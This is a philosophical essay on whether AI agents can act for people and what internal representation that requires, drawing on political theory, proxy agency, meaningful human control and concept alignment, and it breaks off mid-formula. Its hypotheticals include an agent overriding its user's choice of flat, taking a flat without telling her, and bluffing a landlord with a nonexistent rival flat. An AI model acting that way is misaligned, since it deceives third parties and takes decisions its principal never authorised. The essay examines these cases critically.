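# Whether AI systems can represent people's interests, and what internal representation requires

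## What are the two senses of "represent", and how do they meet?

The verb "represent" names two relations. A lawyer represents a client by speaking and acting for him. A map represents a town because its lines are about streets and bridges, and they can be wrong about them. Lawyers and political theorists study how one person can act for another. Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists study how a line, a word or a brain state can be about something else, and researchers who examine the insides of neural networks now study this too. Both relations meet in AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps by searching, writing messages and operating other software. People ask these agents to act for them, which raises the question of whether anything inside the agent has to be about the person for that to work.

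German has separate verbs for the two senses, *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf, as a lawyer does, and *darstellen* for portraying something, as a map does. English uses "represent" for both, and Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, argues that political theorists often fail to distinguish them. In his analysis, the two differ in logical form as well as in meaning. Acting for someone involves two terms (x represents y), while portraying involves three (x represents y *as* z). In his example, a lawyer does both when she represents her client before the court and, in her closing statement, represents him as an innocent bystander.

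If the client is guilty, his lawyer's closing statement portrays him wrongly, but she is still his lawyer and may be an excellent one. The prosecutor may portray him accurately without acting for him. So acting for someone and being right about them can each occur without the other, and anyone who thinks that one depends on the other needs to argue for it.

### Acting for a person

Most discussions of political representation start from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. The book works through the ways people use the word, because, for Pitkin, learning what "representation" means and learning how to represent are closely connected. Her bare definition, to "make present again", leaves almost everything open. What later writers took from her is a set of four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*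 lays out with the test that each implies:

- Formalistic: a representative is someone who holds the position through a procedure such as an election (authorisation), or whom the represented can sanction afterwards (accountability). This view has no test of how well he does the job.
- Descriptive: a representative resembles the people he represents, and the test is how accurate the resemblance is.
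- Symbolic: a representative stands for people as an emblem does, and the test is whether they accept him.
- Substantive: a representative acts on people's behalf and in their interest, and the test is whether the results serve them.

The same person or system can represent someone well on one of the four views of representation and badly on another. A model that predicts a tenant's survey answers without error does very well on the descriptive view, but it may never act on her behalf. A letting agent with a signed mandate from her passes on the formalistic view, but can still fail her interests by putting her in a damp basement.

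On the substantive view, a representative acts for another person, called the principal. Pitkin's formula for this, which *The inter-est between us* (Cohen, 2022) describes as often cited, is "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A representative can meet one of these two demands without the other. A guardian who does what is best for the principal but never listens to him is not responsive, and an assistant who acts on the principal's every word may not serve his interests. Whether acting for someone also requires anything else, such as authorisation, is a separate question.

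### Having content

Someone steps off the kerb, sees a cab coming and steps back. How can a cab that is still twenty metres away affect what she does? A popular answer is that she is in a mental state whose content is that a cab is approaching. The content of a state or sentence is what it is about, together with how it presents that thing. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) illustrates this answer with the example of an approaching cab.

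The *vehicle* is whatever carries the content. On a paper map, the vehicle is ink. In a brain, it might be the firing of a group of neurons. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for people who study the internals of AI models, applies this distinction to neural networks. The vehicle could be the activation of one unit (the number it takes on for a given input) or a direction in the space of all such numbers, and the content could be dog heads or fur. The post also describes the confusion that results when researchers ignore the distinction. In a well-known 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues write that weights connect "features", which places features inside the network, but elsewhere they describe a network looking for a cat's eyes and whiskers, which places features in the picture.

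A map's content has to include what the map attributes to the territory, Fossen's "as z". The post is a little loose in treating the content as the territory itself. A map with the bridge in the wrong place is about the same river as a correct map, but their contents differ. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. An engineer who wants to know what a network will do next can in principle study vehicles alone, but she needs content to ask whether the network has got something right.

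A state *misrepresents* something when its content does not fit that thing. For example, a visitor who looks at a white wall under a hidden red bulb may believe that the wall is red. According to Martínez, any theory of representation has to allow for such errors. This is harder than it looks, because a theory on which a state is about whatever caused it would make the visitor's belief correct.

Some content directs action instead of describing the world. A shopping list with "eggs" on it is not false when the fridge has no eggs. Martínez calls such content imperative, in contrast to the indicative content of a map or a belief, and notes that it can be wrong in a different way, as a command that nobody should obey or advice that nobody should take. In an agent, a state that steers the program towards a result may be more like a shopping list than a map.

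*Concepts* are smaller than whole contents such as "a cab is approaching". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes them as the building blocks of thoughts, but says there is little agreement beyond that. Concepts have two uses, sorting things and drawing inferences. A walker who sees a shape on a fence sorts it under *bird* and expects it to fly off if she comes closer. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes concepts from conceptions, which are the information a thinker uses with a concept. A hunter and a pet-shop owner can share the concept *bird* but have very different information about birds. On the theories that the entry reports as dominant, a thinker can also have a concept while making large mistakes with it, so someone who thinks that arthritis occurs in muscles can still be thinking about arthritis.

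*Metasemantics* is the study of what gives any of these items its content. García-Carpintero, in *Foundational Semantics I*, illustrates how it differs from semantics by quoting the philosopher David Kaplan on Pig Latin, a game in which children move the first sounds of a word to its end. It is a semantic fact that "ohsnay" means snow in Pig Latin, but the reason it means snow is a historical or sociological fact about the people who play the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) notes that the same two questions arise for maps and mental representations. They also arise for networks. "This direction stands for dog heads" would be a semantic claim, and a claim about what in the network's training or use makes it so would be metasemantic. Someone can be confident of the semantic claim without knowing how to defend a metasemantic one, and most people are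 in roughly that position with their own words.

### Preferences, aims, reasons and interests

Pitkin's formula centres on "interest", which can mean either what is good for a person (the objective sense) or what the person cares about (the subjective sense). Cohen, following Pitkin, illustrates the difference with healthcare, which is "in her interest" whether or not she cares about it, while someone who "has an interest in" having healthcare does care. Three related terms are also easy to confuse. A preference ranks options, such as one flight above another. An aim is what a person is trying to bring about. A reason is a consideration that, for that person, counts in favour of an aim or an act.

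Suppose that Tomas asks a travel agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon this weekend. He prefers cheap flights, but his aim is to be at his sister's wedding on Saturday afternoon, and his reason is that she has asked him to give a reading. He also had ear surgery on Monday, and any doctor would tell him not to fly. The cheapest flight lands on Saturday evening, so an agent who follows his preference defeats his aim. An agent who follows his aim and books the Friday flight damages his ear, and so acts against his interest in the objective sense. If his sister calls to say that a cousin will do the reading, his reason is gone, though he may well still want to be there.

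Theorists of representation have long argued over whether a representative should serve people's wants or their interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's chart, some identify a constituent's best interests with the preferences he expresses. Others appeal to objective standards. Cohen cites the philosopher Benditt's remark that it can be in a person's interest to want something he does not want. If that is right, a representative who only satisfies wants will sometimes fail the person. But a representative who overrides wants whenever he thinks he knows better is no longer responsive, so Benditt's remark cannot justify doing that in general.

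AI developers have mostly worked with preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people pick. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption behind the wider practice, that preferences adequately represent human values. A brief from an institute for AI ethics in Munich (IEAI, 2026) likewise treats preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets for an AI system, each with its own purpose. The choice of target matters in Tomas's case because a record of his purchases would include the cheap ticket but nothing about the wedding.

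### Mara's flat

Mara asks an AI agent to find her a flat and negotiate the rent. She writes that she wants "somewhere quiet". Her reason is that she works nights and sleeps by day. Sleeping well is in her interest in both senses of the word, since it is good for her and she cares about it a great deal.

Mara needs quiet during the day, but the usual listing sites rate flats by noise at night. The flat with the best rating in the district is next to a primary school. Another has a very bad rating because the street below is full of bars, but that street is nearly empty from morning until late afternoon. An agent that filters by rating will choose the flat by the school, following Mara's instruction as most tenants would mean it. She may even approve if she sees the rating and forgets to ask when the noise was measured. In that case, her preference between the two flats would also conflict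 with her aim.

Mara ends up beside the school, but that doesn't show whether the agent was wrong about her. It may have had an internal state with the content that she wants quiet nights, in which case that state misrepresented her. Or it may have passed the word "quiet" to a search filter and had no state about her that could be right or wrong.

Political theorists have a version of this puzzle. Michael Saward, whose account Fossen examines at length, analyses representation through the claims people make to represent others. A party for the elderly, for example, claims to act for old people and also portrays them as a group with certain interests. Saward thinks this portrayal is central, and that to represent a constituency is to depict it as having certain needs. Fossen agrees that politics is full of such portrayals but argues that Saward's definition fails to separate the question of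 what is good for old people, or matters to them, from the question of who has the job of acting for them.

If Saward is right, no agent can act for Mara without portraying her somehow. But his claim is about portrayals presented to an audience, and an email to a landlord saying "my client sleeps during the day" would count as one. It leaves open whether the agent also needs an internal portrayal of her.

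Fossen discusses a further worry in connection with the political theorist Lisa Disch. Representatives can shape what people want, and those wants are then no longer an independent check on the representatives. After a week of seeing listings sorted by night-time rating, Mara may start asking for a high rating. Fossen replies by distinguishing a person from the way someone portrays her. The agent's picture of Mara can influence her wishes, but Mara herself, who comes home at eight in the morning, existed before that picture.

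Three questions join the two senses of "represent", and Mara's request raises all of them.

An agent might not need internal states about Mara's aims to act for her. It might be enough that the agent tracks her aims, meaning that its behaviour changes reliably when her aims or reasons change. If she moves to day shifts, for example, it stops looking at flats above bars. Even if tracking requires an inner state with content, that content could be an instruction only about flats ("find one that is silent from nine to four") that doesn't mention Mara.

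An agent looking for a quiet flat for a tenant may not need her concept of quiet. It could use decibel levels between certain hours, or sort streets in a way no tenant would recognise, and still find the right flat. It is less clear whether it would keep doing so when something unforeseen came up.

The agent's words may also need to mean what their readers take them to mean. Suppose it writes to the landlord that Mara will sign for two years if he replaces the bedroom window. The landlord takes this as an offer and orders the glass. Some philosophers and linguists doubt that a language model's output means anything, and if they are right, it is unclear who, if anyone, made the offer.

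## What does it take to act for someone, and can an AI system do it?

Mara's agent has emailed a landlord to say that she will sign a two-year lease if he replaces the bedroom window. A stranger who sent the same email would not have made an offer on her behalf. If the agent did, it must have some relation to Mara that the stranger lacks. Theorists of representation have four main candidates for what that relation requires: that Mara authorised the agent, that she can hold it to account, that it acts in her interest, or that it is responsive to her.

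Some representatives act without *authorisation*, such as an election or a signed mandate. Parents, for example, act for small children who never appointed them. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes informal representatives, who have the role only because an audience treats them as speaking for a group. Some of them do not know they have it. Salkin does not count this treatment as authorisation, because authorising someone means consciously granting them a power, and an audience can give a person influence over other people's affairs without anyone intending it.

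The political scientist Jane Mansbridge separates two meanings of *accountability*. A representative may have to explain what she did and why, or she may face sanctions such as losing her seat. Relying on sanctions makes sense if her interests conflict with the principal's, but then the principal has to watch her closely, and the threat often fails anyway. Mansbridge prefers to put the effort into selecting a representative who already has her own reasons to do what the principal wants. The two can then question each other from time to time to find out whether they still agree. Mansbridge accepts that real arrangements mix selection with sanctions.

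Acting in someone's *interest* is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on her behalf. In *Acting on Behalf of Another*, Edlich and Vandieken imagine that Sally drops her pencil and Chris picks it up because he is about to ask her for a favour. Chris benefits Sally, but he does not act on her behalf, because he doesn't need any power of hers to pick up a pencil. On their analysis, a person acts on another's behalf when the claims, duties or powers he acts on derive from that other person's. They accept that someone can act on another's behalf but against her interests, as a lawyer does when he settles a client's case on bad terms.

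*Responsiveness*, in Pitkin's full statement of it, requires that the principal's wishes be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and that she be capable of judgement and not object to what the representative does in her name. He need not consult her at every step. A solicitor who completes a sale while his client is at sea can be responsive in this sense, provided he would have stopped if she had radioed him to.

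It seems better to say that authorisation, or a substitute such as parenthood, makes someone a representative, while interest and responsiveness measure how well they do the job. If the definition required interest and responsiveness, it would exclude bad representatives, and many exist. Accountability is mainly a way of getting representatives to do the job well.

### Mara asks for the wrong flat

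Suppose that Mara sees the flat next to the school, loves its balcony and tells the agent to take it. Theorists on the two sides of the dispute over wants and interests would disagree about what the agent should do. A *delegate* follows the expressed preferences of the people he represents, a position theorists associate with James Madison, so an agent acting as a delegate would make an offer on the flat that afternoon. A *trustee* follows his own judgement of what is best, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would. An agent acting as a trustee would ignore Mara's message and book a viewing of the flat above the bars.

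Burke argued that a representative owes his constituents his judgement as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion. This applies fairly well to Mara's agent, since part of the point of having an agent is that it notices things. But Burke also thought that Parliament deliberates for one nation with one interest, so a member whom Bristol elects represents the nation rather than Bristol. Mara's agent has no nation to serve, so it could only overrule her by claiming to know her own good better than she does, and a week of working for her gives it little basis for that claim.

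The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld thinks the labels "delegate" and "trustee" combine three separate questions: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how readily they respond to sanctions. Mara's agent could aim only at her good, rely on its own judgement about noise, and give way as soon as she threatens to cancel her subscription. It would then be a delegate in its aim and its response to sanctions, but a trustee in relying on its own judgement.

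The agent can also ask Mara, "The playground is under the bedroom window. Do you still want it?" She can answer in a few seconds. Asking fits Pitkin's idea of responsiveness, because Mara formed her wish without considering a fact that bears on her own aim. In cases like this, what is good for her and what she cares about only seem to conflict, since she cares about sleep and had forgotten about the children.

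Suppose Mara replies that she knows about the school, that her mother lives two streets away and that she will wear earplugs, but the earplugs won't be enough and a year of broken sleep will harm her. The conflict is then real, because the delegate signs and the trustee refuses. Pitkin calls the meaning of representation "paradoxical" because it includes both demands, and she recommends keeping the paradox rather than choosing between them.

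Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, observe that a financial adviser cannot prevent his client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but does not have to help him do it. Likewise, if Mara's agent declines to make the offer, she can still make it herself. But if it takes the other flat without telling her, it does something she never gave it the power to do. So an agent may sometimes be justified in refusing an instruction, but it is hardly ever justified in doing something different in her name instead.

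### Acting by proxy

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) uses the idea of *proxy agency*, the capacity to act through someone else, to explain how something one party does can count as another's act. For example, a landlord sells a house through an estate agent, and a jury announces its verdict through a foreperson. He analyses such an act as two events. The principal transfers a power to the proxy by authorising the proxy, who then exercises that power. On this account, the principal is the author of the result, although the proxy carried it out.

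A principal can pass on only powers that she has, so Mara cannot authorise anyone to sell a flat that she rents. If a proxy goes beyond the power his principal gave him, he becomes the author of the act and owes compensation for the damage, though she may still be liable for supervising him badly. An act can also be hers under one description but not under another. Garcia-Godinez imagines a company that tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy but does not specify the wording, and the spokesperson uses derogatory language. The company announced the policy, but it may not be the author of the derogatory words.

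The two-year offer raises the same problem. Mara asked the agent to negotiate the rent, but nobody settled beforehand whether that included the length of the lease, and the landlord has already ordered the glass. If it did, she made the offer through the agent, assuming that a program's email can be an offer at all. If it did not, she negotiated but did not offer two years.

Garcia-Godinez adds that a proxy may pass his power on to further proxies if the principal's grant allows it. This matters for AI agents, which often hand parts of a task to other programs. He also argues that a proxy must carry out the authorised act but need not act in the principal's best interest, so Mara's proxy can be valid even if he does not care whether she sleeps. Here Garcia-Godinez knowingly departs from a standard legal definition of agency, under which an agent is a *fiduciary*, someone with a duty to put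 another's interests before his own.

### Must a proxy be an agent itself?

Garcia-Godinez requires both parties to be agents, meaning that they can act intentionally on their own decisions. A proxy must also accept the duties of the role, so people cannot simply assign it, as they can assign a piece of paper the status of money. A man may have to pay for the damage his dog does, but the dog is not his proxy, since he cannot authorise it to do anything. Nor is a map the proxy of the person who uses it to find a house. Companies and law firms do qualify. In an example involving AI, Garcia-Godinez treats the IT company that installs the system as the proxy.

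A standing order looks like a counterexample. On the first of each month, a bank's computers pay Mara's rent. The payment counts as hers, yet nobody thinks the computers accepted a role. Garcia-Godinez could reply that Mara pays through the bank, which is a company and can accept a role, or that she pays by means of the computers, as she might use a pen to write a cheque. The comparison with a pen is convincing because her instruction fixed the amount, payee and date, leaving the computers nothing to decide.

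Automated bidding is a little less like a simple tool than a pen is. On many auction sites, a buyer enters a maximum price and the software raises her bid by a small step whenever someone outbids her. She may be asleep when the winning bid goes in, and she doesn't know beforehand what it will be, but she chose the whole rule the software follows. By contrast, a man bidding for her in the saleroom, with instructions to get the clock unless the price gets silly, has to decide what counts as silly.

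An AI agent is much more like the man in the saleroom. The instruction "Find me somewhere quiet and negotiate the rent" doesn't cover windows or two-year terms. Anyone who insists that the agent is only a tool has to say that Mara herself used it to offer two years, although she never thought of doing so. Or they can treat the agent like the dog, so that Mara is responsible for what it does without being the author. That might be a workable rule for courts, but it means giving up the claim that the agent represented her.

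The requirement that a proxy be an agent seems to combine two abilities, choosing and taking on obligations. A proxy with discretion has to choose between possible acts in light of what the principal asked for. An AI system may be able to do this, but it is disputed whether it does so intentionally. Garcia-Godinez follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that an act is intentional only under a description that refers to the agent's beliefs and desires, and it is unclear whether a program has any. A proxy also takes on obligations, including the obligation to pay for the damage if he exceeds his powers, and an AI system has no property that a court could order it to hand over. People have both abilities, so a theory based on lawyers and spokespeople has little reason to separate them, but AI agents may have only the ability to choose.

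### Standing in for someone and standing beside them

Edlich and Vandieken distinguish representing someone from giving her what they call normative support. A representative takes the principal's place in some matter. When a proxy casts an absent member's vote, for example, the member can no longer cast it. A supporter presses another person's claims but remains a third party. In one of their cases, students stop Peter from stealing Dominique's laptop while she is out of the room, and demand that he apologise to her. When she comes back, she can join them in making the same demand.

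Supporters do not need the approval of the person they support. In another of Edlich and Vandieken's cases, a man racially insults Sarah on the metro, and Kyle confronts him although he can see that she would rather let it pass. They hold that Kyle acts on her behalf, whether or not he should confront the man.

The students could demand an apology on Dominique's behalf but could not accept one for her. This suggests judging an AI agent's role by what the other side can deliver to it. If giving Mara's agent a counter-offer counts as giving it to Mara, the agent is standing in for her. If the agent only tells the landlord that his advertisement infringes her rights as a tenant, it is supporting her, as a neighbour could. If it drafts a letter that she reads, changes and sends, she is acting for herself with some help.

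A seminar abstract from the Czech Academy of Sciences distinguishes cases where a client may be said to act through her representative, as when he bids for her at an auction, from weaker forms of representation. In the auction case, the representative extends the client's agency. The abstract also raises the danger that a person may feel alienated from what a proxy does in extending her agency. Suppose Mara reads the correspondence afterwards and finds that her agent got the new window by hinting at a rival flat that did not exist. The negotiation was within the agent's powers and the result is good for her, but she would never have done it that way. Part of the trouble is that the agent's conduct was not guided by her reasons.

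### Is it enough to track a person's reasons?

Work on autonomous weapons has produced a precise version of the idea that a system should respond to people's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what it would take for people to stay in control of machines that select their own targets. One of their two necessary conditions is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that writers in this literature use "moral reason" for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values.

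Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build the condition from two older theories. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person controls an act, in the sense that matters for responsibility, only if the process that led to it can respond to strong reasons for doing otherwise. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot make himself go out, lacks this control. Robert Nozick holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Both theories are about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to show that a system tracks anything. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

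Mara's agent would therefore have to change its search if she moved to day shifts, but not if she still worked nights and asked for somewhere "peaceful" instead of "quiet". An agent that sorts by night-time rating fails the first requirement, even if this month's top-rated flat happens to be silent all day. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a column of mercury, which moves when the temperature of a room changes but not when only the humidity does.

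The idea that tracking a person's reasons is enough to make a system her representative is tempting, because engineers can test for tracking without settling whether a program has intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim that tracking is enough for representation, since they are concerned with control.

If Mara sets her thermostat to 21 degrees because her baby nephew is visiting, the heating stays on after he goes home, since the thermostat responds to the setting and the temperature but not to her reason. With a camera and access to her calendar, it could turn the heating down when the baby leaves and keep the bedroom cool while she sleeps. It would then track several of her reasons fairly well, but it still wouldn't be acting on her behalf in Edlich and Vandieken's sense, because warming a room doesn't use any power that derives from her. If it could also switch her to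 a cheaper gas supplier, it would have such a power, because it could put her under a contract, even though it would track her reasons no better than before.

Responding to someone's aims and reasons is not enough to act for them, because an enemy can do it too. Suppose another tenant wants the same kind of flat as Mara and knows her plans better than her friends do. He uses what he knows to get to each flat before her, so his behaviour changes reliably whenever her aims change. If tracking only means varying with her aims and reasons, he tracks them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can exclude him because they also require a system to implement the reasons it tracks. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* similarly requires behaviour to align with a controller's reasons as well as vary with them.

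This requirement rules out the enemy but not an interfering friend. Mara's brother knows her aims just as well, wants her to achieve them, and signs a lease in her name on the perfect flat without asking her. He tracks her reasons and promotes them, but she has not rented a flat. So tracking isn't sufficient for representation, even when the tracker is trying to help. It isn't necessary for being someone's representative either, since a lawyer who never listens to his client is still her lawyer. But tracking is a large part of representing someone well, especially when the principal's circumstances change.

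Even then, someone has to decide which reasons count, which reopens the dispute between delegate and trustee. Kozlovski reports a proposal that systems should track only *normative* reasons, the good ones, and not the *motivating* reasons people act on. He objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to lose his child's college fund. The man's reasons are terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. Another proposal ranks reasons by how close they are to the immediate act, and lets a nearer reason prevail only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. A car following this rule would let Lucy drive when she feels like it, but take back control if she fails to slow down for an obstruction. The same rule would probably put Mara's sleep before the balcony, which would make the agent a trustee without any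 argument that it should be one.

Kozlovski argues that reasons often fail to settle a choice. Someone may have to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist when neither is better and the two are not exactly equal. An agent that tracked all of Mara's reasons could still find nothing in them to decide between a flat near her mother and one near the river. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom he discusses, thinks that people partly make themselves who they are by committing to one option in such cases. If Chang is right, an agent that picks for Mara takes a decision that belongs to her, however well it knows her, so it should show her both flats.

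### An assistant with the wrong attitude to risk

Two people can want the same things to the same degree, believe the same things about their chances, and still choose differently. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning dinner. Both value an exciting new restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one that takes reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there if they try the new one. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate books the dull one.

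The standard theory of rational choice ranks options by their *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the exciting dinner is worth 22 points, the dull one 10 and no dinner 0, trying the new place is worth 0.5 × 22 = 11 points on average, so under the theory both of them should try it. But a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected value of 4.5, and so does one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Most people care about the difference. In experiments by Holt and Laury (2002), which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition.

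An assistant with information only about Kate's desires and beliefs would therefore send her to the wrong restaurant. Clatterbuck and colleagues think how much this matters depends on whether the assistant is a tool or a representative. People use a tool to bring about a result. A representative also communicates his client's views and interests, and others take him to be acting in her place. Lawyers and personal assistants are representatives, while doctors and travel agents are not. Because others see a representative this way, he has a special duty to act as his client would. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that an AI assistant would fail to represent its user well if it sent emails and arranged meetings with a very different attitude to risk from the user's.

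By this standard, Mara's agent is a tool while it searches the listings and a representative when it writes to the landlord. Suppose it holds out for £50 off the rent while another applicant is waiting, and gets it, but Mara would have accepted the first price rather than risk losing the flat. Has she lost anything? Clatterbuck and colleagues ask the same about a cautious client whose adviser gambles her savings and wins. If the client is cautious only as a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing, but if she minds having risks taken with her savings, the adviser did something she didn't want, even though the bet paid off.

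The argument is most convincing when other people draw conclusions about the principal. The landlord now thinks that Mara drives a hard bargain, and he may treat her accordingly when the boiler breaks. The argument is less convincing as a general rule that representatives should copy their principals. A timid person may hire a lawyer because he is bold, and his boldness does not misrepresent her. But she chose that difference in attitude, whereas Mara did not choose her agent's attitude and may not know about it.

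Copying the user can also be difficult. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a saver who is cautious about each investment and also about how much money she will have at retirement. Safe investments year after year may leave her with a small pension, so an adviser who wants to defer to her caution has to work out whether to apply it to each investment or to her total savings at retirement.

### Who answers for the agent?

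An AI system seems unable to accept a power or to suffer a sanction. Mara can cancel her subscription, but the threat of cancellation gives the agent no evident reason to behave better, whereas the threat of losing his seat gives a politician one. The agent can explain what it did, but the explanation may not describe what actually led to the act. If people must be able to authorise their representatives and hold them to account, this looks like a strong objection to calling any AI system a representative.

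The usual reply is that a person or a company can answer for the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other condition, *tracing*, is meant to ensure this. It requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own responsibility for its behaviour. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which rules out naming a junior employee to take the blame.

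Having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee that anyone can answer for it. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant because accredited software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, which Herbert has no way of knowing. It would be unfair to blame him, he cannot explain the recommendation, and the rejection does not express anything he stands for. The firm that built or sold the software may be a better candidate to answer for the decision.

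On this reply, Mara authorises the firm that runs the agent. The firm can accept the power, give explanations and pay damages, and it uses the software to carry out the work. If Mara runs the agent on her own computer, she answers to the landlord herself. Someone is accountable either way. But where there is a firm, the firm is Mara's representative and the software is its instrument, so the reply does not show that an AI system can represent anyone. For many purposes Mara need not care, provided that the firm is on her side.

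The reply does not establish that it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. On their account, a system can be under meaningful human control while ignoring its operator's reasons in some circumstances, so long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or legislators. Suppose the firm takes a commission from certain landlords and has built the agent to list their flats first. A person understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, and Mara could sue the firm. The agent also reliably tracks human reasons, but they are the firm's reasons, not Mara's.

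Some divided loyalty is harmless or even desirable. Kozlovski's self-driving car should stop at a stop sign even if its passenger would rather not, and a lawyer may not lie to the court for a client. An agent that refuses to invent a rival flat is still fully Mara's agent, particularly if she knows beforehand that it will refuse. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that developers have their own attitudes to risk, and on one of the views they discuss, an assistant may give those attitudes some weight and still be aligned with its user. A developer who worries about lawsuits might make the agent more cautious than Mara is. She could reasonably accept this if the developer told her, but she would have good reason to object to a hidden commission.

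Authorisation does not solve the problem, because on Garcia-Godinez's account a proxy has no duty to act in the principal's best interest. The law could impose a fiduciary duty on the firm, but Mara would have to discover any breach, and the evidence might be a flat that the agent never showed her. Mansbridge's alternative was to select a representative who already has her own reasons to do what the principal wants. With an AI agent, the firm has trained or configured whatever serves as those reasons, so to select well, Mara would have to judge the firm or find out whose aims the system is pursuing.

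## Must a representative share the concepts of the person it acts for?

Mara asked for somewhere quiet, and her agent looked for flats with little noise at night. One diagnosis is that they had different concepts of a quiet flat, and that an agent can't serve what a person cares about until it shares her concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) defend a general version of this claim in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They argue that what a person values, and even what she can value, depends on the concepts she is using at the time. In their example, a pedestrian waiting to cross a road hasn't noticed that she is standing in a bike lane. An onlooker who assumes that she has noticed may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

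*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to people who lack a concept altogether. Young children who watch someone pour the same quantity of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass holds more. Because these children lack the adult concept of volume, they may be unable to agree with an adult on a fair way to share juice. The paper concludes that developers need to align an AI system's concepts with people's before trying to align its values. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) puts the two steps in the same order, and suggests that current training methods work where people and the system already represent the situation alike.

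### Alice and the bakery

The 2023 paper makes the claim precise with *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers what someone wants from what she does. The program looks for a *reward function*, R, which gives each outcome a number according to how much she values it. From the path she takes, it computes P(R | path), the probability of each candidate R given that path. This requires calculating how likely she would have been to take the path if R described what she wanted, which depends on where she thought each step would lead. For this, standard programs use the true *transition function*, T, which gives the probability of each possible next situation for each action. In effect, they assume that she knows how her surroundings work.

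Rane and colleagues drop that assumption. People often leave details out of their picture of a situation to save effort, and then plan with the simplified picture, T′. So the program should infer her wants, R, and her picture together by computing P(R, T′ | path), which is proportional to P(path | R, T′) × P(R, T′).

The main example is Alice, who wants coffee. She would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food place where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place.

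Some made-up numbers show how much depends on what an observer assumes about her. Suppose he starts out thinking it 50% likely that Alice prefers the bakery and, independently, 50% likely that she knows about the passage. If she prefers the bakery and knows the way in, she will go to the fast-food place only 5% of the time. Otherwise she will go there 95% of the time. An observer who takes her knowledge for granted puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at

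0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05.

An observer who allows for ignorance averages over the two possibilities. If Alice prefers the bakery, the chance of seeing her at the fast-food place is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.5. If she prefers fast food, it is 0.95. So after seeing her there, the probability that she prefers the bakery is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 0.34.

The second observer still thinks that Alice probably prefers fast food, but he is unsure enough to ask her or keep watching. Suppose she makes the same choice the next day. On the third day she is in another part of town, where both cafés have branches that open onto the street, and she goes to the bakery. With the same 5% and 95%, the observer who takes her knowledge for granted counts two choices against one and ends at 0.05 again. The observer who allows for ignorance rises to about 0.9, because her not knowing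 about the passage explains the first two choices, while a taste for fast food doesn't explain the third.

In rough outline, the paper simulates a walker crossing a small grid with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some blue blocks. Some blocks have light-blue squares, called notches, that a walker can pass through, but some walkers treat the whole block as a wall. In the hardest scenario, the walker prefers the pink goal, but only one of three grids has a route to it that avoids the notches. A program that inferred only R concluded, confidently and wrongly, that she preferred the yellow goal. A program that inferred both R and T′ got her preference right. When the walkers understood notches, the two programs did equally well.

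The designers knew that notches were the one thing a walker might miss, and they helped the joint program a good deal by building in that possibility. They acknowledge that this hard-coding would be clearly insufficient in real settings, which have countless more features. An observer who considered whether Alice had misread the bakery's opening hours, but not whether she knew about the passage, might do no better than one who assumed she knew everything. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models assistance for people with biased beliefs, describes exact computation of a person's changing cognitive state as intractable, partly because the space of possible states grows over time.

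### How much a wrong picture can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on the damage. They compare a learner that allows for the person's picture with one that ignores it, and state that the gap between their performance on the true task is at most

γ|R|max / (1 − γ)² × the largest L1 gap between T and T′.

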